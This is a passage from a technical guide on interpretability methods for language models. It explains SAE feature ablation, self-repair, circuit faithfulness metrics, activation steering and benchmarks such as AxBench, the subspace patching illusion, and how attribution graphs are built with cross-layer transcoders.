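$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

The KL divergence is 0.11 in the first case and 1.52 in the second. It works on any prompt because the user doesn't have to specify a right answer, and it includes side effects on words the user didn't think to check. But it is never negative, so it cannot show whether the ablation raised or lowered the probability of "Austin".

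### Ablating an SAE feature in a running model

An SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ of the activations $x$ leaves a remainder, $e = x - \hat{x}$. To ablate feature $i$, one might compute the features, set $f_i$ to zero, and pass the new sum on to the next layer. This removes two things, the feature and the remainder. Adding the remainder back solves the problem:

$$x_{\text{new}} = (\hat{x} - f_i d_i) + e = x - f_i d_i$$

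The edit now subtracts only the feature's contribution. For mean ablation, the user instead subtracts $(f_i - \bar{f}_i)\,d_i$, where $\bar{f}_i$ is the feature's average activation.

Suppose the logit of "Austin" is 12 in the intact model, 9.5 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations with every feature on, and 5.5 when the Texas feature is also turned off. Comparing 5.5 with 12 attributes 6.5 logits to the feature, but 2.5 of those come from the SAE's reconstruction error. Comparing 5.5 with 9.5 gives the right figure here, 4, but measures it in a damaged model that may not respond as the original does. Replacing activations at many layers increases the damage because the errors can compound, as *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) notes for transcoders. The paper adds the errors back for a given prompt, which makes the outputs match the original model's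 exactly, so any later change must come from the edit.

The remainder $e$ can also contain some of the information about Texas that the user wants to remove, and this information stays in the model after the ablation. So does the contribution of any related feature, such as one for Texan cities. Attention may also have already copied the information from "Dallas" to the last word of the prompt. Ablating the feature only at the last word then leaves the original at "Dallas", where later attention heads can still read it.

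### Self-repair

Suppose now that the Texas feature directly adds 4 to the logit of "Austin", but the logit falls by only 1 when a user ablates it. Later parts of the model have made up the other 3. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the amount of self-repair as the actual change in the logit minus the change in the component's direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE} = -1 - (-4) = 3$$

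McGrath and colleagues had found this pattern in 2023 in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time. They had expected ablation to lower the answer's logit by at least the layer's direct effect, since it might also break later layers that depend on the missing output. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller than that. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, lowered it less. At the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. Earlier researchers had suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, but this model was trained without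 it.

Rushing and Nanda moved from whole layers to single attention heads and from factual prompts to ordinary text, usually a million tokens per model. Self-repair was still there, but it was noisy. For the same head it varied widely between tokens, and sometimes it exceeded the loss, so that the model did better without the head. Part of it came from a step that researchers often ignore. Before computing logits, the model divides the final vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the division enlarges what is left. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after ablation,

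$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

With a logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02, the logit falls by only 0.21, even though no other component has compensated for the head. Rushing and Nanda attributed very roughly 30% of self-repair to this step. They advised against zero ablation because it changes the vector's length most, and suggested holding the divisor fixed while ablating.

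They also doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does, and that "repair" is the wrong word for it. When ablating a feature with a direct effect of 4 lowers the "Austin" logit by only 1, there are two possible explanations. Later parts of the model may contribute nothing to "Austin" while the feature is present and add 3 once it is gone. In that case, the feature supplied all 4 logits and ablation understates its role. Or later parts may subtract 3 in response to the feature and stop when it is removed. The feature's net contribution was then only 1, which ablation measures correctly.

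To tell the two apart, Ahmad and colleagues had four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements as true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried a little over half of the verdict, and changed them in graded doses instead of deleting them. A backup should do nothing until the signal is mostly gone, whereas a counterweight should respond in proportion to the change. Of 81 later units, 68 responded reliably and linearly, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the responses at two doses in between fairly well. The change in the divisor explained at most 4.5% of the response, far less than in Rushing and Nanda's models. The share of counterweights may be quite different elsewhere, because the study used a single task and units picked for promoting or suppressing words such as "true" and "lie".

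Two other results from 2026 suggest that real backups exist too. On the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small, three attention heads copy the right name to the output. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the margin of 2.57 logits changed by only 0.28. Removing eight known backup heads along with them did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. Gong and colleagues find such heads by ablating each candidate in the intact model and again with the three main heads removed, then ranking candidates by how much their effect grows. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, against 67% for the best score computed from the intact model alone. A browser user can test any two features the same way by switching off the second with the first on, and then again with the first off.

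*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) splits the repair in GPT-2 XL into parts. After ten heads were removed, the repair came to 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression by certain heads and the change in the divisor accounted for some of it, and all remaining components together supplied 0.51, which the paper calls backup. But the 0.51 is a net change that would also include any counterweight outside the known suppressing heads, so it doesn't refute Ahmad and colleagues. They found that seven of the ten heads they could test on the John-and-Mary task followed their straight-line rule, all as counterweights. The other three may work differently.

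### Why a circuit's score depends on the ablation

Researchers also use ablation in reverse. To test a circuit, a set of components and connections that supposedly performs a task, they ablate everything else and check whether the model still does the task. The usual score is faithfulness:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the chosen measure, often a logit difference, for the circuit alone ($C$), the full model ($N$) and the model with everything ablated ($\varnothing$). A score of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full model's result.

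The best-known circuit, for the John-and-Mary task, originally scored 87% on a simpler version of this ratio that leaves out $m(\varnothing)$. The original test replaced whole components with their averages at particular words. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tested the same circuit in other ways. Ablating the connections between components instead raised the median score well above 100%. Resampling gave lower scores than averaging, and ablating at every word gave lower scores than ablating at particular words. Taking a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave higher scores than dividing one average by another.

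On individual prompts, some scores reached tens of thousands of percent. The score is a ratio, so it becomes very large when its denominator is close to zero. If the full model prefers the right name by 0.01 logits and the circuit prefers it by 2, the score is 20,000%. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, likewise argue that extreme scores often come from the definition of the score rather than a defect in the circuit. Small denominators don't account for the shifts in the median, however.

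The type of ablation can change which components look necessary, as it does in a tiny transformer that Miller and colleagues studied. Its weights implement a known program that computes, at each position, what share of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Resampling replaces this information with an identical copy, so the connection looks unnecessary, while zero ablation removes the information and makes the connection look essential. Three automatic search methods seemed to miss part of the true circuit, but all three found it perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined the true circuit by the same kind of ablation that the methods used. They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. On the John-and-Mary task, for example, mean ablation tests only which name the model outputs, while zero ablation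 also tests how it comes to output a name at all.

Later work has found the same sensitivity in newer models. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) report in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that keeping all outgoing connections of a circuit's components, instead of only those the search selected, can raise accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) examines circuits found with counterfactual ablation. Under mean ablation, circuits for the same task scored 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B but 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B.

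One response is to at least compare methods under the same conditions. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) does this with fixed pairs of prompts for four kinds of task. It measures faithfulness ($f$) at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and plots the results as a curve. One score is the area under the curve, which favors circuits that do the task well. The other is the area between the curve and the line $f = 1$, where 0 is best. This score favors circuits that behave like the full model, including its mistakes.

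On the second score, a fast search method called edge attribution patching got 0.03 on the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 when it used counterfactual values, 0.29 with averages and 0.30 with optimal constants. Random circuits got 0.75. This is weaker evidence for counterfactual ablation than it appears, because the benchmark also tests every circuit with counterfactual ablation, and Mueller and colleagues say they expected the result for this reason. The benchmark can therefore be used to rank search methods under one convention but not to choose between conventions.

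Its other half, which bears more directly on browsers, compares methods for finding the part of a model's activations that stands for a given variable, such as the carried 1 in an addition. SAE features did no better than plain neurons, and the best method used the variable to guide the learning of directions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods using nonlinear functions improved substantially on the original ones in a follow-up competition. A feature with a clear label is therefore not necessarily a better target for ablation than a group of neurons.

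### Reading a null result and a large effect

If the margin for "Austin" barely moves, the user may say that replacing this activation with this value, at these words, made little net difference. Before saying that the model doesn't use the feature, the user has to look at its direct effect and at how later components changed, and rule out backups. It also helps to show that the test could have detected an effect. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) does this for a transformer for cell data with 324 attention heads, some of which seemed to encode how genes regulate one another. Ablating these heads did not hurt the model's predictions, but ablating 20 random heads did, so the test was sensitive enough. Two other kinds of intervention also showed no effect.

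A small drop can still show that a component matters. Rushing and Nanda note that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, and that repair is rarely complete. If later components restore 70% of a direct effect of 4, a drop of 1.2 remains, which is still large if most features at that layer cause drops of 0.05. The useful comparison is therefore with the drops from other features, not with the direct effect.

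A large effect shows that the output depends on the component having roughly its normal value on this prompt. Repeating the ablation with other replacement values narrows down why. If zeroing the component has a large effect but swapping in its value from a similar prompt has almost none, the model relies on a constant, as with Yavuz's "capital neurons". Spoofing is a less likely explanation when every replacement gives the same result.

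*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) tests a model that sees examples in which every sum is one too high and learns to answer new sums the same way. After the researchers ablated a set of attention heads, the model gave the ordinary sum 100% of the time, whether they replaced the heads' outputs with zeros, averages or values matched to each problem. If the ablation had merely damaged the model, we would not expect it to add perfectly.

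## Steering: amplifying or suppressing a direction

Ablation removes a feature on a prompt that activates it. Steering usually does the reverse, adding a feature where the model wasn't using it or making an active one much stronger. Many people first learned of the technique in 2024 through Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration in which Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model then kept bringing up the bridge. In one example, which liamobuilds recounts in *Changing How an AI Thinks, From the Inside*, it wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge. The demonstration showed that the feature could make the model talk about the bridge, but not that the model relies on the feature when it mentions the bridge without steering.

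### Adding, clamping and multiplying

Let $x$ be the residual stream at one token, $f$ the feature's activation there, and $d$ the feature's writing direction. The last two columns of the table show how much of the feature is present after each edit at a setting of 10, for starting values of 8 and 0.

| Operation | New state | Starting at 8 | Starting at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add $\alpha$ | $x + \alpha d$ | 18 | 10 |
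| Clamp to $c$ | $x + (c - f)\,d$ | 10 | 10 |
| Multiply by $s$ | $x + (s - 1)f\,d$ | 80 | 0 |

Multiplying a feature's activation cannot introduce an absent feature, so it suits tests of the active features in an attribution graph. Clamping sets the feature to the same level at every token, whatever the text. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) clamp features this way in *Steering LLMs?* and, as in ablation, add the SAE's reconstruction error back.

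Neuronpedia's steering page performs only the first of these operations exactly. Its method of splitting the activations resembles multiplication, but the part along $d$ may not equal $f$, because the SAE computes $f$ with a separate detecting direction. Its cap sets a limit but doesn't clamp a feature to a value.

Each feature belongs to an SAE for one point in the model, and steering adds the feature's vector at that point, so users don't choose a layer. For example, a feature from the source "20-gemmascope-res-16k" acts on the residual stream at layer 20. Users who upload a custom vector must specify the layer and the exact point within it. The only setting for token position extends steering to special tokens, such as the one that marks the start of a text. This implies that steering adds the vector at every ordinary token, not just at "Dallas".

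The strength multiplies the vector, and a second setting multiplies all strengths. Neuronpedia's sample request gives a Gemma-2-2B feature a strength of 38.5 and a multiple of 4, so the software adds 154 times the vector. Whether that is a large change depends on the vector's length and the usual size of the activations at that layer, neither of which the slider shows. Negative strengths need extra care because an SAE feature's activation is never below zero. Subtracting the vector where the feature is inactive creates a state that the SAE cannot express with that feature, rather than reducing the presence of the feature's concept.

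### Why the size of the push matters

Suppose the residual stream at some token has a length of 100, and the steering vector is at right angles to it. Adding a vector of length 10 turns the state by about 6 degrees and hardly changes its length. Adding one of length 200 turns the state by 63 degrees and stretches it to a length of 224. Later layers rescale their input to a standard size, so the part that came from the prompt shrinks to 45% of its former size. The model may never reach such a state without steering.

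In the extreme case the prompt stops mattering. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove that if $\alpha$ grows without limit and the software steers every position, the logits approach

$$\text{Norm}(v)\,W^{\top}$$

where $v$ is the steering vector, Norm is the model's final rescaling step and $W$ is its output matrix. The prompt doesn't appear in this formula, so the model gives the same answer whatever the user asks.

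Useful steering strengths are often closer to 200 than to 10. According to *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026), the steering vector often has to be at least as long as the activation. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, which tried to repeat the Golden Gate demonstration with an open model, found that the best strength was about half the typical size of the layer's activations and that the range of good strengths was narrow.

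A common explanation for the damage at high strengths is that steering pushes activations outside the limited region they normally occupy, and later layers handle such states badly. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes this in its theory. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model* offers a test by using a generative model of a language model's normal activations to move steered states back towards the normal region while preserving their content. In SAE steering of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this correction gave more fluent text for the same amount of the target concept, so leaving the normal region seems to cause at least part of the damage.

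### Dose-response curves

A dose-response curve plots an outcome against the strength of the push. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived the expected curves from a simplified model and compared them with eleven real ones. Their steering vector is a difference of averages: the mean activation over texts that express a concept, minus the mean over texts that don't. In the simplified model, steering changes the probability of a next token $z$ from $p(z)$ to

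$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

where $M(z)$ measures how strongly the first set of texts favors $z$ over the second. The probability of a token rises as long as its $M$ is above the current average, and falls after that.

Suppose a user steers towards Texas on a neutral prompt. "Austin" starts at 5% with $M = 1$, "Texas" starts at 0.1% with $M = 2$, and all other tokens have $M = 0$. At $\alpha = 4$, "Austin" is at 41% and "Texas" at 45%. At $\alpha = 8$, "Austin" is below 2% and "Texas" is at 98%. The combined probability of Texas-related words rises throughout in an S-shaped curve, but most individual words rise and then fall until very few are left. For small $\alpha$, the increase in the model's error on ordinary text is proportional to $\alpha^2$, so doubling $\alpha$ quadruples it.

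The real models mostly behaved this way. For twelve concepts, including joy, evil and medicine, another language model judged whether sampled replies expressed the concept. The curves were mostly S-shaped, except where a punctuation mark became the most likely token and the text broke down. The error on a million tokens of web text was lowest near zero strength, rose on both sides and then leveled off. At a strength of 200, the most likely tokens for "depression" included "sadness" and "despair", but those for "lying" included "truth" and "thieves", so the "lying" vector may have more to do with the subject of lying than with telling lies.

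Other experiments show the same trade-off. In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), the effect of steering against toxicity or towards fear or sadness leveled off at high strengths, while repetition increased sharply and the text became much less predictable to a language model. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model towards seven types of question. Four of the seven scored above 0.9 for matching the target at their best strength, but fluency and format worsened at high strengths. Because a single reply at a single strength is weak evidence, the user should try several strengths and record both the target behavior and the quality of the text.

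An average curve can also hide prompts on which steering backfires. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, found that vectors built from contrasting examples shift behavior the wrong way on many inputs. They trace this to "sharp" directions, along which the model's response bends quickly. Steering along these directions alone reversed the intended effect on 53% to 100% of inputs, depending on the condition. Removing the sharp part shortened a typical vector by less than 3% and barely changed its direction, but reduced the bending by a median factor of four, so nearly identical vectors can differ in how reliably they work.

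The random control for steering adds a random vector of the same length at the same layer and tokens. This control is lenient because random directions in a large space are almost at right angles to any given direction. In GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, a random vector typically has less than 4% of its length along the Texas direction. Steering with a California feature at the same strength is a stricter test. If that also makes the model talk about Texas, the "Texas" feature probably represents something broader, such as American states.

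### AxBench

In 2025 the Stanford NLP Group released AxBench, a benchmark that compares SAE steering with other ways to control a model. Its concepts come from the labels of Gemma Scope features. In the steering task, each method has to work a concept into replies to ordinary instructions. A language model grades every reply 0, 1 or 2 on whether it includes the concept ($C$), follows the instruction ($I$) and reads fluently ($F$). The score is the harmonic mean:

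$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

A reply with grades of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. Any grade of 0 makes the whole score 0, as happens when a reply repeats "baseball" over and over.

The table gives the original results for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models, as reproduced in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) and *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

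| Method | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (trains a small edit to the activations) | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA (trains a small set of extra weights) | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (learns one direction from examples) | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of averages | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

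Asking the model to mention the concept worked five to eight times as well as steering with an SAE feature. Even a plain difference of averages did better than the SAE feature, though only slightly in two of the three columns. Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting a somewhat unfair comparison, since developers train these models to follow instructions.

An SAE feature can score badly because it has little effect on the output, because its label is wrong, or because steering damages the text. Arad and colleagues studied the first cause. They distinguish input features, which detect something in the text, from output features, which promote particular words. To measure the output role, they run the model on the words "In my experience," while strongly amplifying the feature, and check whether the tokens on the feature's promoted list become likely. In Gemma 2, most features in the first half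 of the layers had output scores near zero, while high scores appeared in the last third. Few features did well in both roles.

Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the AxBench result from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues describe the filtered results as a two- to threefold improvement on the published SAE scores. But at layer 31 their result without filtering was 0.387, compared with the published 0.140, so most of the gain there came from other differences in the setup. The filter also drops features that steer badly, while the scores for other methods cover the full set of concepts.

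Jørgensen and Hansen worked on the labels instead. They ran Gemma-2-9B on posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums and looked for features whose activity predicted users' tags, such as "baseball". They kept the best 50 matches per forum and chose a strength for each feature. On several forums, SAE steering now scored about as well as LoRA. It still trailed prompting overall, but the gap had mostly closed on the grade for including the concept. Bad labels therefore explain much of the original result. The remaining gap reflects harm to the rest of the reply, and Jørgensen and Hansen call steering an exercise in "controlled damage".

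Jørgensen and Hansen's results seem to conflict with those of Arad and colleagues. Jørgensen and Hansen chose features by what they detect, and these features also steered well. Dropping the output score from the selection made little difference. Both findings may hold, because Jørgensen and Hansen selected only 50 features per forum from a dictionary of 131,000. The clearest features may promote what they detect, even if features in a random sample rarely do. For a browser user, a label based on top-activating texts is therefore a prediction about steering that may be wrong.

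Jin and colleagues built the first trained method to beat prompting consistently on AxBench. A separate network takes a description of the concept and moves the model's state in three steps, each of which depends on the current state and the surrounding tokens, rather than adding a fixed vector. On concepts not seen in training, the method scored 1.015 on the 2B model, compared with 0.762 for prompting, and 1.113 on the 9B model, compared with 1.091. The lead on the 9B model is small enough to be noise. Taking one step instead of three lowered the 2B score to 0.837. Jin and colleagues suggest that concepts may not correspond to straight lines in activation space. However, their network has 97.6 million parameters for the smaller model and could supply much of the content itself, so its success is weak evidence about how Gemma represents concepts.

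### From "can produce" to "normally uses"

AxBench measures control over the model's output. Successful steering doesn't show that the model itself *uses* the direction. For example, the model may produce the vector that forces the word "Austin" only at a tenth of the steering strength, or in contexts unrelated to Texas.

Steered outputs can mislead people about what a feature detects, as an example from Arad and colleagues shows. They amplified feature 8827 at layer 22 of a Gemma 2 model on the prompt "She saw a". At a moderate strength, the model wrote about a girl whose hair was a mess. At a high strength, it wrote "hair hair hair". But none of the tokens that activated the feature most strongly were among the hair words it promotes. The feature may help the model predict "hair", but steering alone provides no evidence that it detects hair in a text.

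A feature's page helps with part of this problem. The user can look up the feature's normal activations, steer within that range, and check that the feature is active on prompts where the model produces the behavior without steering. Ablating the feature on those prompts should then weaken the behavior. Steering within the normal range is not a complete safeguard, because patching can create an abnormal state even when every value it uses comes from an ordinary run.

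### The subspace patching illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this for patching along a single direction. To patch from prompt A into prompt B along a direction $v$ of length 1, one changes only the part of B's activations that lies along $v$:

$$x_B^{\text{new}} = x_B + (v \cdot x_A - v \cdot x_B)\,v$$

Their example is a network that copies a number. It turns the input $n$ into three hidden values, $(n, 0, n)$, and computes its output as twice the second value plus the third. The output weights ignore the first value, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. Only the third carries the signal. Now take the direction halfway between the first two, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, and patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1:

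1. The hidden values are $(5, 0, 5)$ for the input 5 and $(1, 0, 1)$ for the input 1.
2. Their parts along $v$ are $5/\sqrt{2}$ and $1/\sqrt{2}$. They differ only because of the disconnected value.
3. The patch adds the difference, $4/\sqrt{2}$, times $v$, which is $(2, 2, 0)$. The hidden values become $(3, 2, 1)$.
4. The output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$.

The patch takes a difference from a part that does not affect the network's output and uses it to activate a part that is normally inactive. The output is exactly what it would have been if the patch had replaced the value that carries the signal, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that $v$ represents the input.

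Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the John-and-Mary task. They looked for a direction that carries information about which name came first, using distributed alignment search, which trains a direction to have the desired effect. They searched in an MLP layer that earlier research had found unimportant for the task. Patching along the direction they found removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, but patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. This is suspicious because the whole layer includes the direction. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers, so its output weights ignore at least three quarters of the dimensions. When Makelov and colleagues removed the ignored part of their direction, the effect fell to 13.5%. A direction found the same way in the residual stream kept most of its effect under the same test, going from 140.7%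 to 127.5%, where values above 100% mean that the preference reversed.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test also classifies genuine directions as illusory. They apply it to the third value in the copying network, which actually carries the signal. Removing the part that the output weights ignore turns the direction $(0, 0, 1)$ into $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching along that raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the true direction would count as an illusion. This result depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1 brings the output back to 5, but the same happens with the illusory direction, so the test cannot separate the two in this network. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that the distinction is artificial in their toy example, because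 rotating the hidden values can swap the two directions' roles.

Wu and colleagues also argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a good description of a representation will often include some of those directions. They see such cases as facts about the geometry of networks rather than illusions. They doubt the GPT-2 result too, because patching along the MLP direction made the model switch names in at most 4.2% of cases. They routinely see much higher rates in their own research, around 85% in one study, and they regard 4.2% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already defended their measure, arguing that several components usually share a job, so one that consistently shifts half the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer.

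The comparison with the whole layer is still valid despite this dispute, because it doesn't depend on how the direction is split. If the full layer has almost no effect, either the direction is normally inactive or something else in the layer cancels it. Makelov and colleagues find cancellation implausible, since it would have to occur in nearly every MLP layer that sits between two communicating parts of the model. Either way, the patch reveals an influence that the layer as a whole does not normally have.

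Browser users are less likely to face this problem when they steer SAE features in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expect fewer illusions. SAE training also doesn't select directions for their effect on one chosen answer. The risk is greater for a custom vector trained to produce a particular output, especially if it acts inside an MLP.

### Many vectors, one behavior

Ignored directions raise a further question: is the steering vector that works the only one that would? Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that it isn't. For a small strength, steering changes the logits by approximately $\alpha J v$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the logits respond to small changes in the activations. If some other vector $v_0$ satisfies $Jv_0 = 0$, then

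$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

so $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect. Wherever such a $v_0$ exists there are infinitely many, and output alone cannot show which vector is the model's own representation.

Their experiments support this less firmly than the algebra does. They steered two models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, towards five traits such as politeness. Adding a random vector perpendicular to the steering vector changed the measured trait by an average of about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, which they count as negligible. But each random vector had a length of 1, and they did not scale the steering vector to match. If the steering vector has a length of 10, the addition turns it by only 6 degrees, and the trait would probably change little even if the original direction were unique.

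For sentiment in the Llama model, vectors from two extraction methods pointed partly in opposite directions (a cosine of −0.54), yet their effects differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. That could mean that very different vectors can have the same effect, or that neither had much effect at the strength used. A stronger test would first show that the steering vector has a clear effect relative to no steering, and then compare it with random vectors of the same length.

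## How an attribution graph is built

Ablation and steering test a component that the user has already picked. An attribution graph helps the user pick one by showing which features contributed to the answer on a single prompt, and by what route. Ameisen and colleagues introduced this form of the method in March 2025 and applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each of their graphs describes a substitute made largely of features, rather than the original model itself. The substitute gives the same output as the original on that one prompt, and what a graph can show depends on how researchers construct it.

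### Why the method needs transcoders

Suppose a user wants to know how much a "Dallas" feature in one layer contributes to a "Texas" feature in a later one. The MLP neurons between them respond nonlinearly, so the effect of one SAE feature on another depends on the rest of the prompt. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on one input. Tracing that input doesn't show whether English surnames would have the same effect.

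Transcoders avoid the problem because their features take the place of the MLP's neurons. For two features at the same word, the direct contribution of the earlier to the later is

$$f_{\text{earlier}} \times (\text{dec}_{\text{earlier}} \cdot \text{enc}_{\text{later}})$$

where $f$ is the earlier feature's activation, dec its writing direction and enc the later feature's detecting direction. Leaving out the model's rescaling steps, only $f$ depends on the prompt. The dot product is a fixed connection that holds for every input.

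### The cross-layer transcoder

Dunefsky and colleagues used per-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues let each feature write to the MLP outputs of several layers. Let $x^\ell$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ the output of that layer's MLP. The encoder computes the activations of the layer's features:

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^\ell)$$

JumpReLU turns a value into zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The decoder then reconstructs each MLP's output from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

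$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

In a 10-layer model, a feature in layer 3 therefore has eight writing directions, one for each layer from 3 to 10. Training minimizes

$$L = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_i \tanh\!\left(c\, \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors and the second penalizes active features. $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ concatenates all the writing directions of feature $i$, and the researcher chooses $\lambda$ and $c$. Tanh starts at 0 and levels off at 1. When the expression in brackets equals 3, tanh is 0.995, and doubling the expression to 6 adds only about 0.005. The penalty therefore roughly counts the strongly active features, and making a strong feature slightly weaker barely reduces it.

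A penalty controls the number of active features only indirectly. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes the total at 360 per token across all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base. For each token, the method keeps the features that would write the largest vectors, whichever layers they are in. Layer 16 ended up with about 14 active features per token and the last layer with fewer than one.

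The table shows how well three of these transcoders reconstruct MLP outputs.

| Model | Features in total | Active per token | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1.2 million | 360 | 27.1% |

The first two rows come from Ameisen and colleagues, and the third from Zhuo and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the training texts differ and the two groups may not normalize the error in the same way. The error also varies widely between layers, which the averages don't show. When Zhuo and colleagues gave every layer of the Qwen model the same number of active features, the error was 5% to 12% in the first few layers but over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Their method lowered the error in those middle layers by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. This makes it harder to trace an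 intermediate step such as "Texas", which may well be in the middle of the model.

### The replacement model

With a trained transcoder, a researcher can build the replacement model. It runs like the original, attention included, except that the transcoder's reconstruction replaces every MLP's output. The transcoder's features therefore read a residual stream that contains errors from earlier layers. These errors were absent during training, and they can compound.

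The largest replacement model for the 18-layer model had the same top token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports this as about 50% of prompts from the Pile, a public collection of text, but Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts on which the original model predicted the next token correctly and with less than 80% confidence. Excluding easy tokens probably lowered the match rate and excluding the original's mistakes probably raised it, so the rate on ordinary text could be higher or lower.

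A match on half of such prompts means the features capture much of what the MLPs compute. But on the other half, a graph of the replacement model would explain an answer the original model didn't give, so Ameisen and colleagues don't draw their graphs from this model.

### Correcting the model for one prompt

They use a local replacement model, which they build anew for each prompt. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set out the steps:

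1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, its attention weights and the numbers by which it divides vectors when it rescales them.
2. Replace each MLP with the transcoder's reconstruction plus an error term, $y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell$, for every layer and token.
3. Freeze the attention weights and the divisors at their recorded values.

Freezing makes the calculation linear, except for the step that turns each feature on or off. Normally, a change in one feature can change which positions attention heads attend to, and it rescales everything else at that position through the divisors. In the local model, the heads still copy information between words, but in fixed proportions.

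On this prompt, the local model matches the original exactly, in its internal activations as well as its output. This is no evidence that the two work in the same way, because the match follows from simple arithmetic:

$$\hat{y}^\ell + (y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell) = y^\ell$$

The equation holds for any $\hat{y}^\ell$, so a transcoder with random weights would pass the same test. So would one with no active features, in which case the error terms would supply the MLPs' entire output. A mismatch would mean the software has a bug.

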